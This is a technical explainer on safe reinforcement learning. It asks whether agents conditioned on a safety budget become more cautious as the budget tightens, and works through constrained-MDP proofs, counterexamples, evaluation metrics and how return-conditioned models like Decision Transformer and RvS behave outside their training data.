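# Guaranteeing that budget-conditioned AI policies grow more cautious as limits tighten

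## Safety budgets and what it means to grow more cautious

A safety budget is a number that caps how much harm or risk an AI agent may incur during a task. Some agents take this number as an input, so an operator can tighten or loosen the limit without retraining the agent. Anyone who lowers the budget expects the agent to behave more carefully, and Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* that "stricter constraints typically lead to more conservative behavior". The usual training methods don't guarantee this, because they push an agent to do well at each budget separately and contain no term that compares one budget with another. A tighter limit can therefore produce a riskier agent. It is an open question whether developers can rule that out, including at limits tighter than any the agent met in training.

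### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

These agents are trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It picks an action, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as fifteen seconds of driving. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Learning means adjusting the policy to make the average total reward per episode as high as possible.

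Reward alone handles safety badly. A carmaker could reward speed and subtract a penalty for each crash, but then enough speed makes up for the crashes. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) point out in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* that, whatever weights the carmaker chooses, it cannot control how the best policy balances speed and safety. The remedy is to track safety separately by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. The cost is a non-negative number assigned for unsafe events, and the costs add up over the episode.

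Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for episodes of finite length. One episode of at most $T$ steps leaves a record $\tau$ of states, actions, rewards $r_t$ and costs $c_t$. Its total reward is $R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ and its total cost is $C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy $\pi$ that achieves

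$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]\le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and $d$ is the safety budget. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Some authors also discount, weighting later steps slightly less than earlier ones, which changes the sums but none of the definitions below. The CMDP is the field's common framework, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) builds its account of safe reinforcement learning on it.

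### One policy for many budgets

In the standard CMDP, the developer fixes $d$ before training and cannot change it afterwards. Carrara and colleagues call this a major limitation, and their driving simulation shows why. The agent drives behind slow vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Its reward is proportional to its speed. Each step in the oncoming lane costs $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the episode, so the budget is the largest share of the time that the car may spend in that lane.

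A single trained driving policy takes the safety budget as an input. At a budget of 1, the car immediately moves into the oncoming lane, drives as fast as it can and swerves around oncoming vehicles. At 0.2, it sometimes overtakes but promptly steers back. At 0, it stays in its own lane and drives slowly. An operator can switch between these driving styles by changing the budget.

A budget-conditioned policy is useful when the safety limit needs to vary. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that needs one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. Budgets can also differ between users or change in the middle of an episode, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A developer could set one strict limit for every situation, but strict limits usually reduce reward, and the car would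 drive slowly even on the empty highway. The developer could instead train a separate policy for each limit, but this requires more training. In the experiments of Carrara and colleagues, it took ten training runs for every one that the budget-conditioned policy took. It also provides no policy for a limit that nobody anticipated.

A budget-conditioned policy is a rule $\pi(a\mid s,d)$ that chooses the action $a$ from both the state $s$ and the budget $d$, and that should solve the CMDP for every $d$ in some range. Developers train such policies either online, where the agent acts in a real or simulated environment and learns from the results, or offline, where it learns from a fixed dataset of past episodes. Offline training suits problems like ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, the example in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), because developers cannot let a learning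 agent experiment with real vessels there but have plenty of ship-tracking records.

### Three meanings of "more cautious"

A policy is monotone in the budget if lowering the budget never raises the risk, but this definition is incomplete until the measure of risk is specified. Let $d_1<d_2$ be two budgets, let $\pi_d$ be the policy when its budget input is $d$, and let the random variable $C_d$ be the total cost of an episode under $\pi_d$.

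The narrowest reading concerns the action chosen in a given state. It needs a score $\rho(s,a)$ for how risky an action is, such as the speed it leads to, and it requires

$$\rho\big(s,\pi_{d_1}(s)\big)\le\rho\big(s,\pi_{d_2}(s)\big)\quad\text{for every state } s .$$

(If the policy picks actions at random, average scores replace single ones.) The state is the same on both sides and only the budget differs, so an engineer can easily check the property by examining the network alone, without any driving. But someone has to choose $\rho$, and ordering actions by $\rho$ need not order them by harm. Suppose that a car must gain 40 metres on a slow lorry to overtake it, and that each second in the oncoming lane counts against its safety budget. With a speed advantage of 10 metres per second, the car spends four seconds there. With an advantage of 5 metres per second, every action is slower, but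 the car spends eight seconds there and uses twice as much of the budget.

A second reading skips the actions and compares the average cost of whole episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{d_1}]\le\mathbb{E}[C_{d_2}] .$$

This is the same quantity that the CMDP limits, and the ordering is proven for an exactly solved CMDP. For a trained network, the ordering has to be measured over many episodes from a stated set of starting situations. Even when the ordering holds, the policy can be bolder in some states at the tighter budget, as long as it is cautious enough in others to compensate.

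Averages can conceal disasters, so the most demanding reading compares the whole distribution of cost:

$$P(C_{d_1}>x)\le P(C_{d_2}>x)\quad\text{for every } x\ge 0 .$$

An episode is no more likely to exceed any given level of cost under the tighter budget than under the looser one. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It implies that the average cost is also no higher under the tighter budget, because the average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve $P(C>x)$. The same is true of the tail measures that Carrara and colleagues list as alternatives to the average, including value at risk, the cost that only a chosen small share of episodes exceeds, and conditional value at risk, the average cost within that worst share.

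The converse does not hold, because a policy's average cost can fall while its chance of a very high cost rises. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of exactly 30 in every episode when its budget is 40. When its budget is 20, it incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 150 in the tenth. The average has fallen from 30 to 15, well within the new limit, but the chance of a cost above 100 has risen from zero to one in ten. Lowering the budget has therefore introduced the risk of a serious accident, which the operator may have lowered it to avoid.

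All three inequalities allow equality, so a policy that ignores its budget counts as monotone. This is weak monotonicity, which means only that tightening the limit never increases risk. A reversal is a pair of budgets with more risk at the tighter one.

### Staying within the limit is a different property

Compliance means that the measured cost at a given budget stays at or below that budget, $\mathbb{E}[C_d]\le d$. Monotonicity compares two budgets and does not depend on the size of either limit. Neither property implies the other, as four invented policies show. For simplicity, each policy incurs the same cost in every episode at a given budget.

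| Cost at budget 20 | Cost at budget 40 | Complies at both? | Monotone? | Average violation | Average of cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 5 | yes | no | 0 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 50 | no | yes | 20 | 1.88 |
| 60 | 45 | no | no | 22.5 | 2.06 |

The policy that incurs a cost of 18 at a budget of 20 and 5 at a budget of 40 stays within both limits, but it grows less cautious as the budget tightens, since halving the budget more than triples the cost. The policy that incurs a cost of 50 at every budget is weakly monotone but exceeds both limits.

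A reversal can matter even when both costs are within their limits. It may matter little under the conditions in which the costs were measured, but those measurements come from a simulator or a test track, and operators often tighten a budget because conditions have got worse. If heavy rain triples every cost, 18 becomes 54 and 5 becomes 15. The car on the tight budget now far exceeds its limit of 20, while the same car on the loose budget would have met even the tight limit. The operator increased the cost by lowering the limit, which is a natural response to danger. Monotonicity makes that response safe to rely on even when nobody trusts the absolute numbers. It does not replace compliance, however, as the policy stuck at 50 shows.

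The usual scores do not pick this up. Yao and colleagues measure safety by the violation

$$\max\{0,\ C(\tau)-d\}$$

and average it over the budgets tested. Every cost below the budget gives the same value, zero, so the well-ordered policy in the table and the reversed one both score a perfect 0. Even among violations the score compares each cost with its own limit and never with the cost at another budget.

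Another common score divides the cost by the budget. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the standard protocol of a public benchmark. They test each agent at three budgets (20, 40 and 80 for one family of tasks), average the three ratios, and count the agent as safe if the average is below 1. Of the two compliant policies in the table, the reversed one gets the lower ratio, 0.51 against 0.81. Averaging can also hide a violated limit. For example, costs of 28, 24 and 40 at those three budgets give ratios of 1.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.83. This agent would count as safe, although it exceeds the tightest budget and has a higher cost there than at the next budget up.

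Finding reversals takes a different but simple calculation. For each pair of budgets $d_1 < d_2$, one can compute $\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[C_{d_1}]-\mathbb{E}[C_{d_2}]\}$, which is 13 for the policy that costs 18 and 5. Readers can also look for reversals in plots of cost against budget, which both Yao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues print, by checking whether the curve falls anywhere as the budget grows. Averages over a limited number of episodes are noisy, so a small apparent reversal may be due to chance, and so may an apparently correct ordering. Because the budgets between those tested always remain unchecked, a proof would be more useful than a longer list of measurements.

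### Between the trained budgets and beyond them

A budget-conditioned policy must handle far more budgets in use than it was trained on. Yao and colleagues, for example, trained on budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at steps of five from 10 to 70. Six of the ten new budgets lie between trained ones, so the policy can interpolate from limits on either side. The other four, two below the trained range and two above it, require extrapolation because all the trained budgets lie on one side.

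Budgets tighter than any seen in training are more dangerous than budgets looser than any seen in training. Networks commonly fail outside their training range by continuing to behave as they did at its edge. Suppose that a policy uses 55 of a budget of 60 and still uses 55 when the budget rises to 70. It is more cautious than it needs to be, but it stays within the limit. Now suppose that it uses 18 of a budget of 20 and still uses 18 when the budget drops to 10. It is still weakly monotone, but it exceeds the limit by 80 percent. The successful extrapolation that Liu and colleagues report is to limits looser than the training data, so it is little evidence about tighter ones.

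Training data also tends to be scarcest at tight budgets. Bai and colleagues warn that policies can break their limits when an offline dataset contains few low-cost episodes. Online training can create the same shortage. Carrara and colleagues built a small maze with a risky corridor that gave high reward and a safe one that gave less. When the agent explored only to maximize reward, its data came mostly from the risky corridor, and the policy trained on that data did badly at low budgets. Drawing the starting budget evenly from the whole range during exploration fixed the problem in the maze.

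In the driving simulation, the same method exceeded a budget of zero, producing an average cost of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the whole episode in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to a network that underestimated future cost. Zero was within the range of budgets used in training, so the method exceeded its limit even without extrapolating to new budgets. For operators, the tightest setting is the worst place for such an error, because people choose it when an accident would do the most harm.

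Some budgets are too tight for any policy to meet. If every way through a junction carries some danger, so that the lowest achievable average cost is 3, no policy can meet a budget of 2. Monotonicity still makes sense for such budgets. A car given a budget of 2 should at least be no more dangerous than the same car given a budget of 10.

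## A problem solved exactly: what tightening the limit guarantees

Suppose a developer has a complete model of the environment, with every transition probability, reward and cost, and can compute the best policy for each budget separately. For these exact solutions, the average cost per episode never rises when the budget falls, as long as the developer breaks ties in favour of the policy with the lower average cost. The proof is short, and it is useful to follow because specific steps in it fail for trained agents.

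### The exchange argument

Let $d_1<d_2$ be two budgets. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy for $d_1$, with average total reward $\bar R_1$ and average total cost $\bar C_1$, and define $\pi_2$, $\bar R_2$ and $\bar C_2$ in the same way for $d_2$. Suppose the policy for the tighter budget has the higher average total cost, so that $\bar C_1>\bar C_2$.

Since $\bar C_1\le d_1<d_2$, the developer could have used $\pi_1$ at the looser budget but preferred $\pi_2$, so $\bar R_1\le\bar R_2$. If $\bar C_2<\bar C_1$, then $\bar C_2<d_1$, and the developer could also have used $\pi_2$ at the tighter budget but preferred $\pi_1$, so $\bar R_2\le\bar R_1$. The two rewards would then be equal, and the developer would have chosen $\pi_1$ at $d_1$ even though $\pi_2$ had the same reward and a lower cost. The tie rule forbids this, so $\bar C_1\le\bar C_2$.

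Carrara and colleagues include the tie rule in their definition of an optimal policy: it must stay within the budget, then maximize reward, and then have the lowest cost among policies that tie on reward. Without this rule, the order can reverse, so that a tighter budget produces a higher-cost policy. Suppose two routes tie for the highest reward, at costs of 4 and 9. Both are optimal if ties are ignored, so a solver that returns whichever it finds first may choose the route that costs 9 at a budget of 10 and the one that costs 4 at a budget of 20.

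The argument requires only that the budget limits a single number and that the same set of policies is available at both budgets. It doesn't depend on states, probabilities or the Markov property. It would even apply to neural networks of a fixed size, if training found the best network for each budget separately. A budget-conditioned network doesn't meet that condition, because it uses a single set of weights for every budget, and training can sacrifice performance at one budget to improve it at another. The argument also covers budgets that no policy can meet, as long as the developer then uses the policy with the lowest achievable cost, because no policy chosen at a looser budget can have a lower cost.

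Economists study such results under the name monotone comparative statics, the general theory of when an optimal choice moves in one direction as a parameter changes. Donald Topkis laid its foundations in 1978, and *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) derived a necessary and sufficient condition. One part of that condition, single crossing, requires that if a larger choice beats a smaller one at some value of the parameter, it also does so at every higher value. Here the choice is the average cost and the parameter is the budget. A higher-cost policy that beats a lower-cost one under a tight limit still beats it under a looser one, because loosening the limit changes no policy's reward and rules out no policy.

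### Computing the best policy for every budget

Exact solutions are practical when states and actions are few. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the standard method, drawing on theorems from Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, the share of time (with later steps discounted) that it spends in each combination of state and action. Average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these shares, so finding the best policy becomes a linear programme, the well-understood problem of maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The budget is the number on one side of one constraint.

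With one safety budget, there is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in every state except at most one, where it chooses between two actions at random. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that the developer can cover a range of budgets by changing only the odds of that random choice. Outside the range, the best policy may be very different, so lowering the budget slightly may change the agent's behaviour abruptly. Even then, lowering the budget never raises the average cost. Shwartz and Altman (1991) had earlier used a linear programme to study how optimal values and policies respond to changes in the problem's parameters.

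A budgeted Markov decision process treats the budget as an input and solves the CMDP for all budgets together. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the idea for online advertising, where the cost is the money that an advertiser spends on a customer. Let $V_t(s,b)$ be the highest average reward obtainable from state $s$ with $t$ steps left and budget $b$. Leaving out discounting, their method works backwards from the last step with

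$$V_t(s,b)=\max_{a,\;b_{s'}}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s',b_{s'})\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b .$$

The action uses up some of the budget, and the policy divides the rest among the possible next states $s'$ so that the average allocation stays within what remains. Boutilier and Lu show that the best division gives budget first to the next state where each unit adds the most reward. Some next states receive more than the remainder and others less, so the agent's budget can rise mid-episode without any error.

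They prove that $V$ never falls as the budget grows and that it is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the one before. Concavity depends on allowing random choices. If a budget lies between the costs of two good options, the agent can pick the higher-cost one just often enough to use the whole budget on average. Beyond some budget, $V$ may level off because extra cost no longer increases reward.

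The exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because the number of straight segments in the curve can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For an advertising model with only 15 states, the curves averaged 3,066 segments per state and took about 1,055 seconds to compute. Approximating all but the last five rounds of the calculation cut the time to 29 seconds, with a relative error of at most 2.3 percent.

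Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous states, such as positions and speeds. In ordinary reinforcement learning with discounting, each update brings any two estimates of future reward closer together, so repeating it leads to a single answer. They prove that the budgeted update lacks this property. In their counterexample, two estimates of the cost of a risky action differ by a tiny amount, and the budget covers only the lower one. The calculation using the lower estimate allows the risky action and its large reward, while the other allows only a safe action that earns nothing. The difference in estimated reward stays large no matter how small the difference in estimated cost. The method converged in their experiments, and they conjecture that it does so when reward rises slowly enough with cost, but they have no general guarantee that it reaches the exact solution for which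 the order holds.

### Policies that are only nearly optimal

A trained policy usually falls somewhat short of the best reward. Suppose that $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both stay within their budgets and that each earns within $e$ of the best reward possible there. If $\bar C_1>\bar C_2$, each policy still fits the other's budget, so neither can earn more than $e$ above the other:

$$|\bar R_1-\bar R_2|\le e .$$

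A reversal can therefore occur only between policies with nearly the same reward. Reversals are most likely where using more of the budget adds little reward, for instance on the flat part of the curve, where a policy can waste a large amount of budget without losing any reward.

Concavity also limits how large the reversal can be. Let $m$ be the slope of the reward curve at the looser budget, so that the last unit of budget there buys $m$ of reward. A policy that leaves some of that budget unused gives up at least $m$ for each unit. Since $\pi_2$ gives up at most $e$ in total, it leaves at most $e/m$ unused and costs at least $d_2-e/m$. Policy $\pi_1$ costs at most $d_1$, so

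$$\bar C_1-\bar C_2\le \frac{e}{m}-(d_2-d_1).$$

For example, suppose each unit of budget is worth 2 in reward and both policies are within 10 of the best. The policy with a budget of 20 then cannot use more than one with a budget of 40, but it can use up to 3 units more than one with a budget of 22. Greater caution is therefore harder to guarantee when the budget tightens slightly than when it tightens a lot.

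The bound assumes that the policy at the tighter budget stays within its limit. If it exceeds the limit by $v$, then $v$ has to be added to the right-hand side. The driving policy of Carrara and colleagues overshot a budget of zero by about 0.1, so the bound could not rule out a reversal between budgets of 0 and 0.05, however good the policy's rewards were.

For a given shortfall in reward, policies are least prone to reversals at low budgets, where the curve is steepest. But training data is also scarce there, which tends to enlarge both the shortfall and the violation and so make reversals more likely. The bound doesn't determine which effect is larger for a particular agent, and developers seldom know $e$, because measuring it requires the optimal reward, which they were unable to compute.

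Replacing the limit with a penalty gives a bound that does not depend on the slope. The standard version, which Carrara and colleagues use as a baseline, maximizes $\bar R-\lambda\bar C$, where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Let $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$ be two prices. Each exact solution does at least as well at its own price as the other solution does, and adding those two inequalities gives

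$$(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)(\bar C_1-\bar C_2)\le 0 .$$

A higher price never leads to a higher cost, even without a rule for breaking ties. If both solutions fall short of the optimum by up to $e$, the cost at the higher price $\lambda_1$ can exceed the cost at the lower price $\lambda_2$ by at most $2e/(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)$. Setting a price does not determine the cost, so the developer must find by trial a price that keeps the cost below 20.

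### The order covers only the quantity that the budget limits

Even a perfect solver can make a disaster more likely when an operator tightens the budget. Suppose an agent has three options. Option A always earns a reward of 6 and costs 5. Option B always earns 5, and it costs 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise, for an average cost of 4. The third option is to do nothing, which has no reward or cost. The budget limits the average cost, and the agent may choose at random between options.

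| Budget | Best choice | Average reward | Average cost | Chance of a cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 6 | 5 | 0% |
| 4.5 | A or B, half the time each | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 4 | B | 5 | 4 | 4% |
| 2 | B or nothing, half the time each | 2.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the budget from 5 to 4 reduces the average cost, as the exchange argument guarantees, but raises the chance of a cost of 100 from zero to 4 percent. The agent could also meet the budget of 4 by choosing A 80 percent of the time and otherwise doing nothing, but this earns only 4.8, so an exact solver picks B.

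Spending in Boutilier and Lu's advertising model also varies widely around the average. In their simulation of 1,000 customers with an expected spend of 10 each, actual spending averaged 10.012 with a standard deviation of 15.24, and it exceeded 10 for 32.7 percent of customers. An advertiser can accept this because money saved on one customer covers overspending on another, and Boutilier and Lu recommend average limits for such situations. The case for average limits is weaker for physical harm, because safe journeys do not compensate a person who is injured on another one.

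One reply is that the developer limited the wrong quantity. The exchange argument works for any single number that describes a policy's risk, so a developer who fears large accidents can instead limit the probability of a cost above 50. Option A then satisfies every limit, and the agent never switches to B. This answers the objection only for the number the developer chose to limit.

Suppose the limit applies to the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes. At a limit of 5, the agent chooses A. At a limit of 4, its best choice is to pick B one time in twenty and otherwise do nothing, which earns 0.25 on average. With A alone, it could earn at most 0.24, by picking A one time in twenty-five. Tightening the limit therefore raises the chance of a cost of 100 from zero to 0.2 percent, even though the limit is on a measure designed to capture bad outcomes.

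Adding limits does not automatically help. If an operator tightens two limits together, the old policy may satisfy one new limit but break the other, and the exchange argument then fails because the old policy is no longer available for comparison. For example, a car allowed less time in the oncoming lane might overtake on the hard shoulder more often, even under a lower hard-shoulder limit, if its use of the hard shoulder was well below the old limit. The argument still rules out an increase in both limited quantities at once.

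### Limits on every episode

A stricter kind of limit applies to each episode rather than to the average. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the requirement that the running total of cost never exceeds the budget $B$ at any point:

$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every step } k\Big)=1 .$$

Their example is a car's fuel tank, which has to last on every trip, not just on average. When costs are non-negative, this requirement limits the highest total cost that has a nonzero probability. That is again a single number, so the exchange argument applies. With the three options above, the agent chooses A at a limit of 5 and does nothing at a limit of 4, and it never risks a cost of 100.

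Average cost, however, can now rise as the limit tightens. Suppose that option B earned 7 instead of 5. Under a per-episode limit of 100, the agent would choose B, at an average cost of 4. Under a limit of 5, it would have to choose A, which removes the possibility of a disaster but raises the average cost to 5.

Per-episode limits also require the agent to track how much of the limit it has used. McMahan and Zhu show that a policy without this memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, because it must either act cautiously throughout or risk breaking the limit. They therefore add the running cost to the state and allow only actions that cannot push the total over the limit. A lower limit shrinks this set of actions, as it also does in Brahmanage and Kumar's learned action filter.

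Finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit, is a special case. If each step offers one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, the best policy is the best way to pack the bag. McMahan and Zhu offer an approximation that is efficient under conditions on the size of the costs. It may exceed the limit slightly, which brings back the violation term $v$.

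The reward curve is no longer concave either. In the three-option example, the best reward drops from 6 to zero as soon as the limit goes below 5. The bound on the size of a reversal relied on the slope of the curve and fails here. The simpler result, that the two rewards differ by at most $e$, still holds for policies that comply.

Enforcing a limit in every case, rather than on average, can reduce returns. Boutilier and Lu compared their average-limit policy with one that tried not to exceed the budget for any individual customer. With 10,000 to spend on 1,000 customers, the average-limit policy returned 18,110 and the stricter one 6,329. The stricter policy followed a simple rule and was not the best possible, so the gap probably overstates the loss from strictness. Developers could instead set a very low average limit, but McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily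 worse than the best one that respects the per-episode limit.

### Single steps can move the other way

The guarantee covers the total cost of an episode, but the cost of an individual step can still rise as the budget falls. Suppose a car on a main road can turn off now, briefly crossing the oncoming lane at a cost of 1, and then follow a quiet road at no further cost, for a reward of 8. Or it can stay on the main road and overtake several lorries later, at a cost of 3, for a reward of 10. With a budget of 3, the car stays on the main road and incurs no immediate cost. With a budget of 1, it turns off, which lowers the total cost from 3 to 1 but raises the immediate cost from 0 to 1.

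Immediate cost is therefore the wrong score for checking monotonicity action by action. An engineer who used it to test the car would report a reversal even though the policy is correct. Requiring immediate cost to fall with the budget would prevent the car from turning off, which is the only way to earn 8 within a budget of 1.

The lowest future cost that an action makes possible is a more promising score, but it can also fail. Suppose the car can also stay behind the lorries on the main road all the way, at a cost of 0 and for a reward of 1. The lowest possible cost is then 0 for staying on the main road and 1 for turning off. With a budget of 1 the car should still turn off, because the best mixture of staying behind the lorries and overtaking within that budget earns only 4. Tightening the budget from 3 to 1 has again moved the car to the action with the higher score. The expected cost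 of the action together with everything the car will go on to do under that budget does fall, but calculating it requires predicting the car's future behaviour.

Monotone comparative statics explains why a guarantee about the total doesn't extend to every step. Average cost is one number, but a policy consists of many decisions, and guaranteeing that they all move in the same direction requires a further condition on how they interact. Roughly, taking more risk in one decision must never make risk in another less attractive. A shared budget tends to produce the opposite, because cost incurred now leaves less for later. Similarly, a family whose income rises may spend more in total but buy fewer bus tickets. *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (Quah, 2007) identifies conditions under which optimal choices increase as the set of permitted choices expands, and applies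 them to consumers, producers and investors. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that much weaker conditions are enough when only two cases are compared, which would suit an operator who switches between two fixed budgets. A developer would still have to check such conditions for each task, and the car's choice between the two roads shows that even in a simple task, the decisions may not all move in the same direction.

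The order on average cost also applies only from the starting situation for which the developer solved the problem. In ordinary decision problems, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan reaches, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on long-run average behaviour can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, and that limits on each individual run avoid the problem. In a budgeted decision process, the exchange argument applies again at a later state, but to the budgets the policy assigns there, which need not follow the order of the starting budgets. For example, an agent that starts with a budget of 3 may spend it all on the first step, while an agent that starts with a budget of 1 saves it for the next state and incurs the higher cost there.

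## Decision Transformer and RvS: agents asked for returns outside their data

The exchange argument depends on a solver that can compare all the available policies at each budget, which return-conditioned agents don't do. They learn by imitating recorded episodes, both good and bad. Given the total reward, or return, that the operator wants, they predict the action that usually preceded that outcome in the records. If costs replace rewards, the requested return becomes a safety budget, which is how the Constrained Decision Transformer takes its cost limit. Researchers tested the reward version first, including with requests beyond anything in the training data.

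### How return conditioning works

Training starts by labelling every step of every recorded episode with its return-to-go, the reward still to come from that step to the end:

$$g_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

An episode with rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 2 gets the labels 10, 7, 7 and 2. At each step the network receives the state and the label, and has to predict the recorded action. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error

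$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_t-\pi_\theta(s_t,g_t))^2\big].$$

To use the trained agent, the operator sets the first value, $g_1$, to the requested return. After each step the agent subtracts the reward it just received, so $g_{t+1}=g_t-r_t$. If the operator requests 10 and the first step yields a reward of 3, the next input is 7, and the network predicts an action that typically preceded a further return of 7 in the training data.

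Nothing else ties the request to the result, and training measures the error only at returns that occur in the data.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds its agent on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The agent reads the last few dozen steps as a sequence of tokens, with one token each for a step's return-to-go, state and action. A mechanism called attention weights how much each token contributes to the prediction. The weights add up to one, so a token can gain influence only if others lose it.

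RvS, short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", is a simpler design by Scott Emmons and colleagues. Its feed-forward network receives only the current state and the request, expressed as the average reward needed per remaining step.

### Requests above the best recorded return

Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from Decision Transformer over a wide range on Atari games and simulated walking robots, and measured the average return it achieved. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On the game Seaquest, requests above the best return in the data sometimes worked.

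The Seaquest result is encouraging, but the recorded play was weak. Decision Transformer scored only 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, so a slightly better player could earn returns well above those in the data. An agent asked for a lower cost than any in the data has less room to improve, because cost cannot fall below zero and the lowest recorded cost may already be close to the lowest achievable.

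Cost and budget can also be highly correlated even if cost sometimes rises as the budget tightens. Suppose an agent incurs costs of 14, 11, 30, 41 and 50 at budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The correlation is 0.96, yet the agent incurs more cost at a budget of 10 than at a budget of 20.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied requests for returns outside the training data. Their main example is walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with three datasets from a public benchmark. The "medium" dataset holds a million steps from a policy that performs about a third as well as an expert. "Medium-replay" holds the experience an agent gathered while training up to that level, so most of its episodes have low returns. "Medium-expert" combines a million steps from the medium policy with a million from an expert.

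On the medium and medium-expert data, RvS kept its performance when the requested return rose above the best recorded return. On the medium-replay data, its performance dropped quickly past a certain point. Decision Transformer's performance stayed level on all three datasets.

To explain the difference, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention lets Decision Transformer ignore an unfamiliar return token and still predict a sensible action from the state tokens. RvS cannot do this, because the request and the state enter the same layer of the network together. They tested the idea with DT-Concat, a version of Decision Transformer in which each state and its return-to-go form a single token, so the network cannot give weight to one without the other. Over ten training runs, DT-Concat followed the requested return closely within the data, but its performance degraded quickly once the request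 fell outside it. The experiment supports the explanation well, since the rest of the transformer stayed the same.

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose has two parts. The first makes training draw more often on high-return episodes. It sorts the episodes into 20 groups by return and samples group $b$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|\bar r_b-\hat r|}{\kappa}\Big),$$

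where $f_b$ is the group's share of the episodes, $\bar r_b$ its average return and $\hat r$ the best return in the data. The exponential favours groups near the top, and the fraction stops very small groups from dominating.

The second part trains the network on requests that never occurred. It takes the best 5 percent of episodes, raises their return labels by a random amount so that the initial request is at least the best return in the data, and trains the network to predict the same recorded actions. The network learns to imitate the best episodes when a request exceeds their returns. When Nguyen and colleagues applied this step to all episodes instead, results on the medium-replay data were poor because the network learned to imitate bad episodes when given high requests.

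The scores below come from requests for an expert's return, averaged over ten runs, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Robot and dataset | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| walker2d, medium-expert | 102.2 | 107.6 | 99.8 | 108.2 |
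| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |

The collapse is worst on HalfCheetah, where RvS scored about zero on the medium-replay data. Both parts of the remedy raised the RvS score on the walker2d medium-replay data, from 54.0 to 61.2 with the weighting alone, to 62.0 with the altered labels alone, and to 72.8 with both. Nguyen and colleagues used only the weighting for Decision Transformer because that model was already stable.

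A simpler fix would be to cap requests at the best return in the data. But Nguyen and colleagues found that no single cap suited RvS on every dataset. RvS did best at 80 percent of the best recorded return on one walker2d dataset and at 100 percent on the other two.

### What the two failures mean for a budget

When asked for returns outside their training data, Decision Transformer did not adjust its behavior, while RvS broke down. Suppose an agent has learned from episodes that cost between 20 and 80, and an operator sets a budget of 5. An agent that ignores the change acts as it would with a budget of 20, so it incurs four times the permitted cost. An agent that breaks down may choose actions that suit no budget. If its cost rises to 60, tightening the budget from 20 to 5 has tripled the cost.

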